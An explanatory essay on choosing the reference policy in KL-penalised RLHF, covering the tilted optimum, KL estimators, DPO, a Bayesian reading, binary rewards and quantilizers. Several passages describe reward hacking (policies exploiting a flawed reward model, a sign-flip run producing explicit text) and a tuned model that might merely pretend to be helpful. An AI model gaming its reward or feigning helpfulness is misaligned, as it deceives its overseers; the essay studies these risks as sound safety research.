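# Choosing the reference policy in KL-regularised alignment

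## What the reference policy is and what the penalty does

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy. Developers usually build one in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces the base model, which continues text but hasn't been tuned for behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers turns the base model into the SFT model. Developers then train the policy against a reward. The policy produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

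The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to human comparisons. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the network to score the preferred answer higher. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer can supply the score instead. In both cases the score is a proxy reward. Training raises it, but whether the answers improve depends on how closely it matches what the designers want.

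Training of this kind can carry a model a long way from where it began. The reference policy, or simply the reference, is a frozen distribution from which developers measure that drift, and most often it is a copy of the model as it stood before the reward training. The training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for the drift:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, ρ)

Here π is the policy being trained, ρ is the reference, x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and r is the reward. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this kind of penalty is the most popular safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most implementations still had it in 2026.

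The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the trained policy, of each answer's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and an answer counts as one nat in the average if the policy makes it e (about 2.7) times as probable as the reference does. The coefficient β is the reward that the policy must gain to justify one nat of divergence.

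The average runs over the policy's own answers, and this makes the measure lopsided. A policy pays heavily for producing text that the reference considers very improbable. It pays much less for no longer producing something that the reference would have produced. (Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL divergence, which has the opposite habit.)

Subtracting β · KL(π, ρ) is the same as adding β times the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its answers are, plus β times the average log-probability that the reference assigns to those answers. The entropy term rewards variety of any kind, and the log-probability term rewards text that is likely under the reference.

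### The tilted distribution

The objective has an exact optimum, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Writing out both averages as sums over answers gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

Divide by β, and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so that everything fits inside a single logarithm:

J(π)/β = − Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

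This looks like a negative KL divergence, except that the quantity in square brackets does not sum to one over all answers and so is not a distribution. Call its sum Z, and divide by it:

q(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now q is a proper distribution. Replacing the bracket with Z · q(y) leaves

J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π, q)

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, and the policy has no influence on it. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore q itself, the tilted distribution: the reference's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then renormalised. (Bayes's rule has the same shape, with the reference in the place of the prior.)

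Taking the ratio of two answers a and b under q makes Z cancel, and what remains is the most useful formula in the subject:

log[ q(a)/q(b) ] = log[ ρ(a)/ρ(b) ] + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

After ideal training, the log-odds of two outputs equal their log-odds under the reference plus the reward difference divided by β. If two outputs earn the same reward, their relative frequency therefore depends only on the reference. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the trained policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β tells the reader almost nothing without the scale of the reward. An output with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

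A very large β keeps the policy at the reference, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call this second limit preference collapse, since a policy with a single answer cannot reflect what a minority of raters preferred.

The tilted distribution is the optimum of the objective, but training only approaches it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a reward they knew exactly, a classifier of positive and negative product reviews. They estimated the tilted distribution's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(reward/β), then compared it with the reward their trained policies achieved at the same KL divergence. After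 two million training samples a significant gap remained, though longer training largely closed it.

### Three answers and two references

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a plain one with reward 1, a good one with reward 2, and a nonsensical one that the reward model wrongly scores 6. Reference A gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Reference B gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so it is ten times as likely as A to produce the nonsense.

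With reference A and β = 2, the multipliers are exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 1.154, 0.788 and 0.201, and dividing each by their sum, 2.143, gives the probabilities after training. The same steps give the other columns of the table.

| Answer | Reward | Reference A | After training: A, β = 2 | Reference B | After training: B, β = 2 | After training: A, β = 0.5 |
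|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 70% | 53.8% | 70% | 31.1% | 0.3% |
| Good | 2 | 29% | 36.8% | 20% | 14.7% | 1.0% |
| Nonsense | 6 | 1% | 9.4% | 10% | 54.2% | 98.7% |

With reference A and β = 2, nonsense rises from 1% to about 9% of outputs, but the policy still gives mostly sensible answers. With reference B and the same reward and β, nonsense becomes the most common output, at about 54%. With reference A and β reduced to 0.5, it rises to about 99%.

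The log-odds rule shows why. Under reference A, the log-odds of nonsense against the plain answer start at log(0.01/0.70), or about −4.25. When β = 2, the reward difference of 5 adds 2.5, which brings them to −1.75, so nonsense remains less likely than the plain answer. Under reference B, the same addition raises the log-odds from −1.95 to +0.55, so nonsense becomes more likely. When β = 0.5, the reward difference adds 10, which is more than enough to overcome the starting value of −4.25 under reference A. Under that reference, nonsense overtakes the plain answer once β falls below about 1.18.

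In the same example, a policy that always gave the nonsense answer would earn reward 6, at a divergence from reference A of log(100), or 4.6 nats. With β = 2 the penalty is 9.2 and the objective is −3.2, far below the 1.34 that the unmodified reference scores. With β = 0.5 the penalty is only 2.3 and the objective is 3.70, very close to the best possible value. The penalty does not depend on whether an answer is nonsense. With β = 2 it works because reference A rarely produces this answer and β is large enough for that rarity to matter.

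The good answer gains probability in only one of the three cases, even though its reward is twice that of the plain answer. This is because the tilt weights each answer by its exponentiated reward, which is far larger for the nonsense answer.

### Computing the penalty from sampled tokens

The KL divergence is easy to sum over three answers, but a real language model has too many possible outputs to sum over. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in one task it wrote continuations of 24 tokens, so each prompt had more than 10^112 possible continuations. Practical systems instead estimate the divergence from the answers that the policy already samples during training.

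To compute the penalty, the training code samples an answer from the policy and runs its tokens through both the policy and the reference. Each network returns the probability it gave each token, given the tokens before it. The log-ratio for the whole answer is the sum of the differences between the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities for each token. For example, suppose the policy gave the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and the reference gave them 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. The ratios are 2, 1 and 5, so the answer is ten times as probable under the policy, and the log-ratio is log(10), about 2.3 nats. With β = 0.1, the training code would subtract 0.23 from the answer's reward. The log-ratio of a single answer is negative when the reference gives it a higher probability than the policy does, but the average over many answers sampled from the policy converges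 to the true KL divergence.

During training, the reference only scores text that the policy has written, and no gradient passes through it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts it as one of the four large models that a standard system keeps running, along with the policy, the reward model and a critic that estimates future reward. Engineers often store the reference at reduced numerical precision to save memory.

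The penalty is easy to implement wrongly, which matters when reading experimental results about it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examined two common estimates of the penalty and two places to put them. K1 is the plain log-ratio just described. K3 takes the reference's probability for each token divided by the policy's, then subtracts one and the logarithm of that ratio. It has the same average as K1 and usually less noise. Either estimate can go into the reward, where the training algorithm treats it as a fixed number, or into the loss, where the software differentiates it directly.

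Only K1 in the reward gives the gradient of the objective at the top of this section. When K1 is in the loss, differentiation removes the reference's log-probability because it does not depend on the policy's weights, and the remaining gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The code still runs and reports a KL value, but on average the reference has no influence on training. In the experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, the runs with K1 in the loss either behaved like runs with no penalty or became unstable. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tried.

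K3 in the loss is popular because GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt) spread it widely. It trained stably, but its gradient is that of a forward KL divergence at each token, so training no longer targets exactly the tilted distribution. K1 in the reward did better in these tests. With β = 0.05 and the Qwen model, its average relative gain over K3 in the loss was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. With the Llama model, the larger gain was on mathematics, at about 16%, compared with 4% outside it. Two models and one training set are weak evidence for a ranking. The difference in gradients does not depend on these results, however, and it means that two papers can both report "a KL penalty with β = 0.1" even though their models were trained towards different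 objectives.

### The reference inside the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the sampling, and trains the policy straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reference is still there. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, ran the derivation of the tilted distribution backwards: if a policy is the optimum for some reward, then the policy and the reference together reveal what that reward must have been. Rearranging the formula for q gives

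r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about choices between two options. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b equal to σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the awkward term log Z(x) appears twice and cancels. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

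− log σ( β log[ π(w|x) / ρ(w|x) ] − β log[ π(l|x) / ρ(l|x) ] )

An answer's implied reward is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. Training increases the preferred answer's implied reward relative to the rejected answer's. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss on every pair is log 2.

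The three-answer example shows how much the implied reward depends on the reference. After ideal training with reference A and β = 2, the policy gave the good answer a probability of 36.8% and the plain answer 53.8%. Putting these into the formula with reference A's 29% and 70% gives an implied reward gap of 1.0, which is correct, since the rewards were 2 and 1. Using reference B's 20% and 70% instead gives a gap of about 1.74 for the same policy, three quarters larger. The implied reward in DPO is therefore defined only relative to a reference. Raheja and Pochhi add that it is undefined where the reference gives zero probability and poorly calibrated where the reference gives very little.

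*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit. In reward-based training, the penalty applies at every step to what the policy has just produced. The DPO loss contains log-ratios only for the answers in a fixed dataset, and its link to the penalised objective holds at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi point out that nothing actively keeps the policy near the reference before it reaches that optimum, and they take this to be why DPO overfits more easily than PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the most common algorithm in early RLHF).

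### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates its use on chatbots. KL control, a branch of control theory from the 2000s, studies agents that maximise a reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs, froze one copy, and tuned another with rewards for obeying rules of melody, such as staying in key, beginning on the tonic and not repeating a note too often. They acknowledged that the rules were an incomplete measure of a good tune. The frozen copy was meant to preserve what the network had learned from real songs while the rewards corrected particular faults, and the entropy part of the penalty was meant to keep the melodies varied.

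The tuning seems to have worked. The share of notes in overlong repeats fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the tuned melodies to those of the original network. A comparison model trained with only the rules, and no frozen copy to keep it close to the original network, drifted until its notes were about as likely under that network as random ones.

The second experiment in *Sequence Tutor* is closer to the nonsense answer. The researchers rewarded a network for writing valid, drug-like molecules as strings of characters, and the tuned network favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules. Average scores on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues explained that simple strings scored well on the other rewards and that carbon was already highly probable under the pretrained network. As with reference B, the penalty does little to discourage an easy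 way to score when the reference already favours it.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to a large pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with rewards learned from human choices. They gave three reasons for using it. First, it acts as an entropy bonus. Second, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, since that model was trained only on text of a certain kind. Third, in the tasks where people judged the style of a story's continuation, the penalty was part of the task definition, because the judges were asked only about style and the reference had to supply coherence and relevance to the topic.

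They also trained a policy on the sentiment classifier with no penalty, and it wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Using only an entropy bonus gave gibberish too. I think the second result is more telling, because it shows that the penalty does more than keep the output varied. The entropy bonus did that too, but it lacked the part of the penalty that depends on the reference policy.

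An accident in the same project showed that staying near the reference can keep text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model optimised for the lowest ratings while still writing natural language. Because the instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, the model soon produced only such text, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem after the run had finished.

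Choosing β was also difficult. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference, so for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence and adjusted β to reach it. Their controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description.

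Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a setup that later work mostly copied. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on summaries of Reddit posts, used the resulting SFT model as both the starting point and the reference, and trained against a reward model with PPO. They give two of the earlier reasons for the penalty. It encourages exploration and deters collapse onto a single kind of output, and it keeps summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. The third reason mostly no longer applied, because the SFT model had already been trained on the task.

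### The usual candidates

Three kinds of model commonly serve as the reference. The base model is the natural choice when reward training starts directly from pretraining. The SFT model is the most common choice. Besta and colleagues say the reference is usually the checkpoint right after supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert also names the instruction-tuned model. Lambert lists a third option, an earlier checkpoint from the reward training, which suits a project that trains in several rounds. Some recent recipes use no reference.

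These labels cover some variation. *A Comedy of Estimators* used the starting model as the reference in every run. This was a base model for Qwen and an instruction-tuned one for Llama. Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on books for their story tasks. They also lowered its sampling temperature, which makes probable tokens more probable, and used the resulting distribution as the reference. By the log-odds rule, changing the temperature counts as changing the reference.

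Older work on control used a wider range of reference policies. Jaques and colleagues mention one method that used the policy from the previous iteration as its prior, and another that used a uniform distribution, under which every action is equally likely. With a uniform reference, the second half of the penalty is constant and only the entropy bonus remains, and Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish in this setting.

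The starting point and the reference are separate choices, even though one model usually serves as both. The starting point affects how training approaches the optimum and how close it gets in the time available, but the optimum itself depends only on the reference, the reward and β. If a developer started from the SFT model but measured drift from the base model, the objective would pull the policy towards a tilted version of the base model, undoing some of the supervised fine-tuning wherever the reward did not offset the penalty for keeping it.

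## The reference as a prior to be updated

The tilted distribution has the form of Bayes's rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) take this literally in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In their account, the reference is a prior that gives each output a plausibility before the reward is considered. The reward is evidence, and training approximates the posterior. On this view, developers would need the penalty even if the reward were perfect.

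Korbak and colleagues begin with training on reward alone, which moves all the probability to the best output, or to several that tie. They call this distribution collapse, and Raheja and Pochhi call it preference collapse. More exploration would not prevent it, because a policy that had tried every possible sequence would still converge on those with the highest reward. A better reward would not prevent it either. Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that could produce only the best sequence.

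That claim is most convincing for a model without a prompt, which is the setting Korbak and colleagues use. With a prompt, collapse means one answer per question, and someone who wants a sentence translated may want only one. In a footnote, they reply to this objection that a model that keeps a full distribution also keeps a measure of its uncertainty, which tends to be well calibrated in larger models. They add that the most probable output is often poor, and that methods which use many samples, such as taking the most common answer among several chains of reasoning, improve on it. The point about uncertainty is stronger. An output can be the most probable one under a model without having the highest reward, so the poor quality of the most probable output is little evidence about a policy that has collapsed onto the highest-reward one.

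### How a reward becomes evidence

Suppose each answer y has some chance of being acceptable, equal to exp(r(y)/β). A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest reward from every score arranges this without changing the trained policy. Now draw an answer from the reference ρ. The chance that it is acceptable is

P(acceptable) = Σ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) = Z

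and Bayes's rule gives the distribution of answers, given that the answer is acceptable:

P(y | acceptable) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the tilted distribution q. In the three-answer example with reference A and β = 2, the prior odds are 70 to 1 for the plain answer over nonsense. Evidence of about 12 to 1 for nonsense reduces those odds to about 5.7 to 1.

Exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute. Variational inference is the standard way round this: pick a family of manageable distributions and find the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The derivation of the tilted distribution already contains that divergence. Multiplied through by β, its last line reads

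J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, q)

This identity makes penalised reward training a form of variational inference. J(π)/β is a lower bound on log Z, the log probability of the evidence, and the gap between them is the policy's divergence from the posterior. In the three-answer example with the original rewards, the best score any policy can reach is β log Z = 1.524. The unmodified reference scores 1.34. Its divergence from q is 0.092 nats, which multiplied by β gives the shortfall of 0.184. The policy that always gives the nonsense answer scores −3.2, and its divergence from q is 2.37 nats.

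The mathematics predates its use on language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states, describes it as a known result in control as inference, a field that treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference. Korbak and colleagues further argue that the divergence explains the objective's success, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. Their evidence is Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimises the forward KL divergence from a target distribution. Because it averages over samples from the target instead of the policy, it can't be rewritten as reward maximisation, yet they report that it does about as well as penalised reinforcement learning. Reward maximisation without a divergence, by contrast, degenerates. I'd accept their first conclusion more readily than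 the second. The comparison shows that matching a target can avoid collapse, but not whether the reference belongs in the target.

Under the Bayesian reading, β also sets the weight of the evidence. Halving β has the same effect as seeing every piece of evidence twice. The reading does not specify the right weight, and Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers little guidance on such settings. It also does not explain why reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

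### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues claim that the practical advantage of this view is that it separates modelling from inference. Developers first decide which distribution they want (modelling), and then look for a way to sample from it (inference).

Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define a target. If a dialogue system must never curse but may otherwise behave normally, the target can give zero probability to every output that contains a curse and keep the rest in their original proportions. Given a target, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the model's weights, while other methods leave the model alone and change how it generates text. The simplest of these is rejection sampling, which draws an answer from the reference, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise tries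 again. The accepted answers follow the tilted distribution exactly. With reference A and β = 2, about one draw in nine is accepted, which is practical for three answers but unworkable for a reward that almost no draw satisfies.

The division separates two failures that look alike. A policy may be bad because its target is bad, such as one that gives 54% of its probability to nonsense, or because training never got near a good target. More training makes the results worse in the first case and helps in the second. In discussion of the work, Korbak said he thought researchers neglected the choice of target more than the approximation, since they rarely wrote the target down or analysed it. The reference is one of the target's two parts, so on this view choosing it deserves as much care as designing the reward.

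### Rewards that only pass or fail

A verifiable reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and here the Bayesian view makes its cleanest prediction. Let A be the share of the reference's outputs that pass. The tilt multiplies the probability of each passing answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the failing ones alone before renormalising:

q(y) = ρ(y) · exp(1/β) / [ 1 − A + A · exp(1/β) ] if y passes

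q(y) = ρ(y) / [ 1 − A + A · exp(1/β) ] if y fails

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first line by exp(1/β) turns the denominator into A + (1 − A) · exp(−1/β). As β falls to zero, the second term vanishes, so the probability of each passing answer approaches ρ(y)/A and that of each failing answer approaches zero. The limit is the reference conditioned on passing, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filtered model. We can sample from it by drawing answers from the reference and discarding the failures.

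A vanishing penalty is different from no penalty. When β is exactly zero, every policy that always passes earns the same reward, whether it repeats one correct proof or keeps the reference's whole range of them. Khalifa and colleagues saw what training does with that freedom when they rewarded a model for any text containing the word "Paris". A second mention earned nothing, but the model still converged on text that repeated the word as often as possible. Any positive β breaks the tie. For a policy that always passes,

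KL(π, ρ) = KL(π, filtered model) + log(1/A)

so the filtered model is the cheapest way to pass every time, at a cost of log(1/A). For a reference that passes 10% of the time, the cost is 2.3 nats.

Even with the reward fixed at 0 and 1, the effect of a given β depends on the reference. The odds of passing under q are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. A reference that already passes 90% of the time needs no tilt. He suggests that developers choose the pass rate they want, estimate A from a batch of the reference's outputs, and calculate β from the two.

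### Where the pass/fail limit breaks down

All this describes the best of all possible distributions. A neural network can represent only some of them, and Dymetman argues that it will often be unable to represent the filtered model. To match that model, the network must adjust its probabilities at every branching point so that the passing answers keep their relative frequencies, which is much harder than memorising one passing answer.

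With a small β, the objective pushes training towards the easy solution. For two policies π and π′ with pass rates μ and μ′, the difference in the objective is

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β · [ KL(π′, ρ) − KL(π, ρ) ]

As β shrinks, even a slightly higher pass rate outweighs any loss of variety. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of which pass. One candidate passes 93% of the time and keeps the passing outputs in the reference's proportions. The other passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Substituting his numbers into the formula gives the narrow candidate the higher score once β falls below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both, but the network may not be able to represent it.

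He then trained a policy small enough for him to compute everything exactly. The outputs were sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passed if its first and last tokens matched. The reference passed about 35% of the time. The policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not condition on the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one sequence. The six other passing sequences, which have about 49% of the probability under the filtered model, had almost none.

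Training the same restricted policy to minimise the forward KL divergence from the filtered model kept it much closer to that model and gave it far more variety. Dymetman treats this as evidence against the standard penalty. But the more varied policy passed only about 39% of the time, hardly more often than the reference. In this example the network's limits forced a choice between passing and variety, and a developer who needed correct answers might well prefer the collapsed policy.

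When Dymetman gave the policy access to both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered model exactly, but ordinary gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed at small β. The early gradient towards passing was so steep that training reached a narrow solution before it came near the broad one. Training first with a moderate β and then continuing at the small β greatly reduced the problem. The training path therefore matters even when the target is right and the policy can represent it. Dymetman calls his argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and we cannot tell from an experiment with 27 possible outputs how large the effect is in a real language model.

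### Tuning as a way to pick out a conditional

The Bayesian reading matters to some researchers because a safety strategy depends on it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) starts from the idea that a pretrained model may be a predictor that, given some observations, predicts what else one would observe. Developers could then get useful work from it by conditioning it on circumstances in which a careful human would write what they need. This is attractive because a predictor of safe humans need not have goals of its own. Reward training could undermine this strategy by turning the predictor into some kind of agent, and the change would be hard to detect from outside.

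In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are interested in the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", that a tuned model behaves like the pretrained model conditioned on something. A prompt can condition a model on a particular text, but a reward can condition it on a description, such as "some text that meets these requirements", which a prompt cannot easily do. If the theorem of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, a KL penalty is a good way to make the hypothesis true. The penalty also suits the requests developers usually have in mind. For example, someone who asks for a world a little more beautiful than ours does not want the output that best convinces a judge of its beauty.

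However, the reward does not determine which conditional training produces. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model tuned to be helpful, which could end up predicting either a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would score well. A reward for beautiful images could select for beauty, for the rater's taste, or for a simulated flatterer who wants the rater's approval.

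A little algebra shows how much then rests on the reference. Treat the reference as a mixture of possible writers, each with a prior weight. The tilt multiplies a writer's weight by the average of exp(r/β) over that writer's outputs. Two writers who produce the same text on every training prompt get the same multiplier, so if the reference favoured the sincere helper over the pretender by three to one, the tuned model does too. No choice of β changes that ratio. (A real network may not contain anything like a mixture of writers, and whether it does is close to the question that the hypothesis raises.)

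Hubinger and colleagues suggest tightening the correspondence by using the log of a probability as the reward. If the reward is the log of people's estimate of the probability that an output has some property, then with β = 1 the tilt is an ordinary Bayesian update on that property. With β = 0.5, the tilt squares the probability, as if two independent observers had reported the same thing. Using a log probability fixes the scale of the evidence, though the estimates may still be wrong.

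The theorem also describes training that has converged. A commenter on the online version of Hubinger and colleagues' work asked whether the penalties used in practice are so weak that training resembles an update on 50 copies of each example. The reply was that training approximates a Bayesian update only after enough steps to converge, and that nobody yet knows how fast this happens for large models. Hubinger and colleagues note that mode collapse, in which tuned models settle on one good kind of answer and neglect others, departs from the theory and may be a sign of more worrying departures. They are less troubled than Korbak by the lost variety itself, because a pretrained model sometimes writes things that no human would, and a predictor of humans might be safer with a narrower distribution.

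### Is closeness to web text worth anything?

Korbak also presented the argument on the Alignment Forum, where several commenters accepted the mathematics but disagreed with the conclusion drawn from it. One argued that a model should usually converge on the single output that looks best given its beliefs, because the best action is not random. This commenter thought staying close to the original distribution looked like a hack, and preferred to work out what one wants and optimise that. Someone who needs ten different solutions can reward a solution for succeeding where the earlier attempts failed, and there is no particular reason to expect web text to provide the right kind of variety.

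On this view the penalty is still useful, but for more modest reasons, much like those of Stiennon and colleagues. It sustains exploration, and it slows changes in the policy so that the reward model, and perhaps a human overseer, can still evaluate its outputs reliably. Both purposes are temporary, because a developer who had a flawless reward model, or could continuously retrain an imperfect one, would have little reason to keep the policy close to the old distribution.

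Korbak replied that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences, since it contains human knowledge, reasoning and values. If so, learning to adjust it is easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, and the reward model needs to be accurate only on text that resembles what people write. He added that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly and should keep some prior. His paper with Perez and Buckley offers some support for this, reporting that annotators in two early RLHF projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. This is a good argument for a prior when the evidence is noisy, but it covers less than the original argument, which was supposed to hold for a perfect reward too.

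Another participant defended the penalty from the view of alignment as conditioning. They argued that people may never be able to give good feedback on something as hard to judge as whether a model is telling the truth, and in that case staying close to existing data is an important protection against bad feedback. Staying close to that data is also principled if the goal is a model that predicts the world well.

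Another objection was that the penalty may be unnecessary in practice. One commenter expected that when training changes the policy only a little, any sensible way of limiting the change would work, including PPO's limit on each update. Korbak answered that such methods contain an implicit KL penalty and so still update a prior. That seems right for short training runs. But PPO limits the distance from the policy's own recent version, so many small updates can add up to a large change, and nothing pulls the policy back to where it began. Hubinger and colleagues think the choice between explicit and implicit penalties may matter little in practice, but they doubt that the formal result covers implicit ones.

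When pressed about models that act in the world, Korbak conceded that collapse onto the best action in each situation is arguably what one wants. He suggested that the disagreement comes down to whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. For a decision-maker, closeness to the original model may have only instrumental value. A critic responded that the paper had never justified its claim that collapse onto the best output is bad, and that anyone who values diversity should put it in the objective. I think the critic is right about the missing justification. The identity proves that the target of penalised training is a posterior, but one needs a further reason to want that posterior, either distrust of the reward or a use for the reference distribution itself.

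### The base model or the SFT model as the prior

If the goal is a conditioned predictor, the base model is the natural prior because it is the predictor being conditioned. A model that has had supervised fine-tuning may still serve as the prior. Hubinger and colleagues expect such fine-tuning to be mostly harmless when the new data resemble pretraining data, since it then works like more evidence of the same kind. They worry more about data that the model wrote itself or that someone selected for high reward, and they consider training on high-reward samples to be essentially a form of reward training.

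For everyone else, the choice depends on whether the example answers are evidence worth keeping. Take an output y and write the penalised reward with the SFT model as the reference:

r(y) − β log[ π(y)/ρ_SFT(y) ] = r(y) + β log[ ρ_SFT(y)/ρ_base(y) ] − β log[ π(y)/ρ_base(y) ]

The right-hand side has the base model as its reference and an extra reward for text that fine-tuning made more likely. Choosing the SFT model as the reference therefore means keeping the base model as the prior and treating the example answers as evidence alongside the reward. The posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. This is sound if the examples contain something the reward misses, such as a usable format or a refusal to guess. If the same people wrote the examples and judged the comparisons, their tastes may count twice.

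With a pass/fail reward, the choice of reference also determines the mix of correct answers, because the tuned policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference. Using the base model therefore preserves unusual solutions that fine-tuning on example answers made rare, along with any odd formatting the checker accepts. A developer who compares the two references should also adjust β. If the base model passes 10% of the time and the SFT model 50%, the β that raises the base model to 90% would raise the SFT model to almost 99%, and the comparison would confuse the effect of the prior with the strength of the update.

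## The reference as a limit on harmful outputs

A developer who doesn't need the reference's variety may still want to keep the trained policy close to it, because the reference seldom produces disastrous outputs. If optimisation makes each of the reference's outputs only somewhat more or less frequent, disastrous ones should stay rare, including those that nobody thought to penalise. This argument requires less of the reference than the Bayesian view does, because the reference must almost never produce a terrible answer but needn't be a guide to good ones.

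A KL penalty limits the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference. An older proposal from AI safety research limits the ratio for each output, which gives much stronger protection against rare disasters.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the concern about such agents with one whose only task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a reference distribution, such as a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities.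 With q = 1 it copies the reference, and as q shrinks it approaches the maximiser.

A plan that lowers cancer rates by spreading another terminal illness might score well on a carelessly specified objective. Few people would try it, so it makes up very little of the high-scoring slice. The same is true of handing the whole job to a maximiser, an obvious loophole for an agent that aims only for a good enough result.

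The guarantee follows from one property, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states and proves: a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. Inside the slice it divides each probability by q, outside it the probability falls to zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. Let c(y) be the harm that output y causes, which is zero or positive, and let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. Then

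Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ρ(y) · c(y)

The expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is therefore at most ten times the reference's. Designers can use this bound without knowing c, as long as they believe the reference's expected harm is low enough for ten times as much to be tolerable.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under this kind of guarantee. An adversary who can attach harm to any outputs, provided that the reference's expected harm stays at some value k, will put all of it on the output whose probability the strategy raised by the largest factor. The strategy's expected harm is then k times that factor, so limiting the worst case means capping the factor. A quantilizer gets the most utility under a cap of 1/q because it raises the probability of the best outputs by the full factor until the probabilities sum to one.

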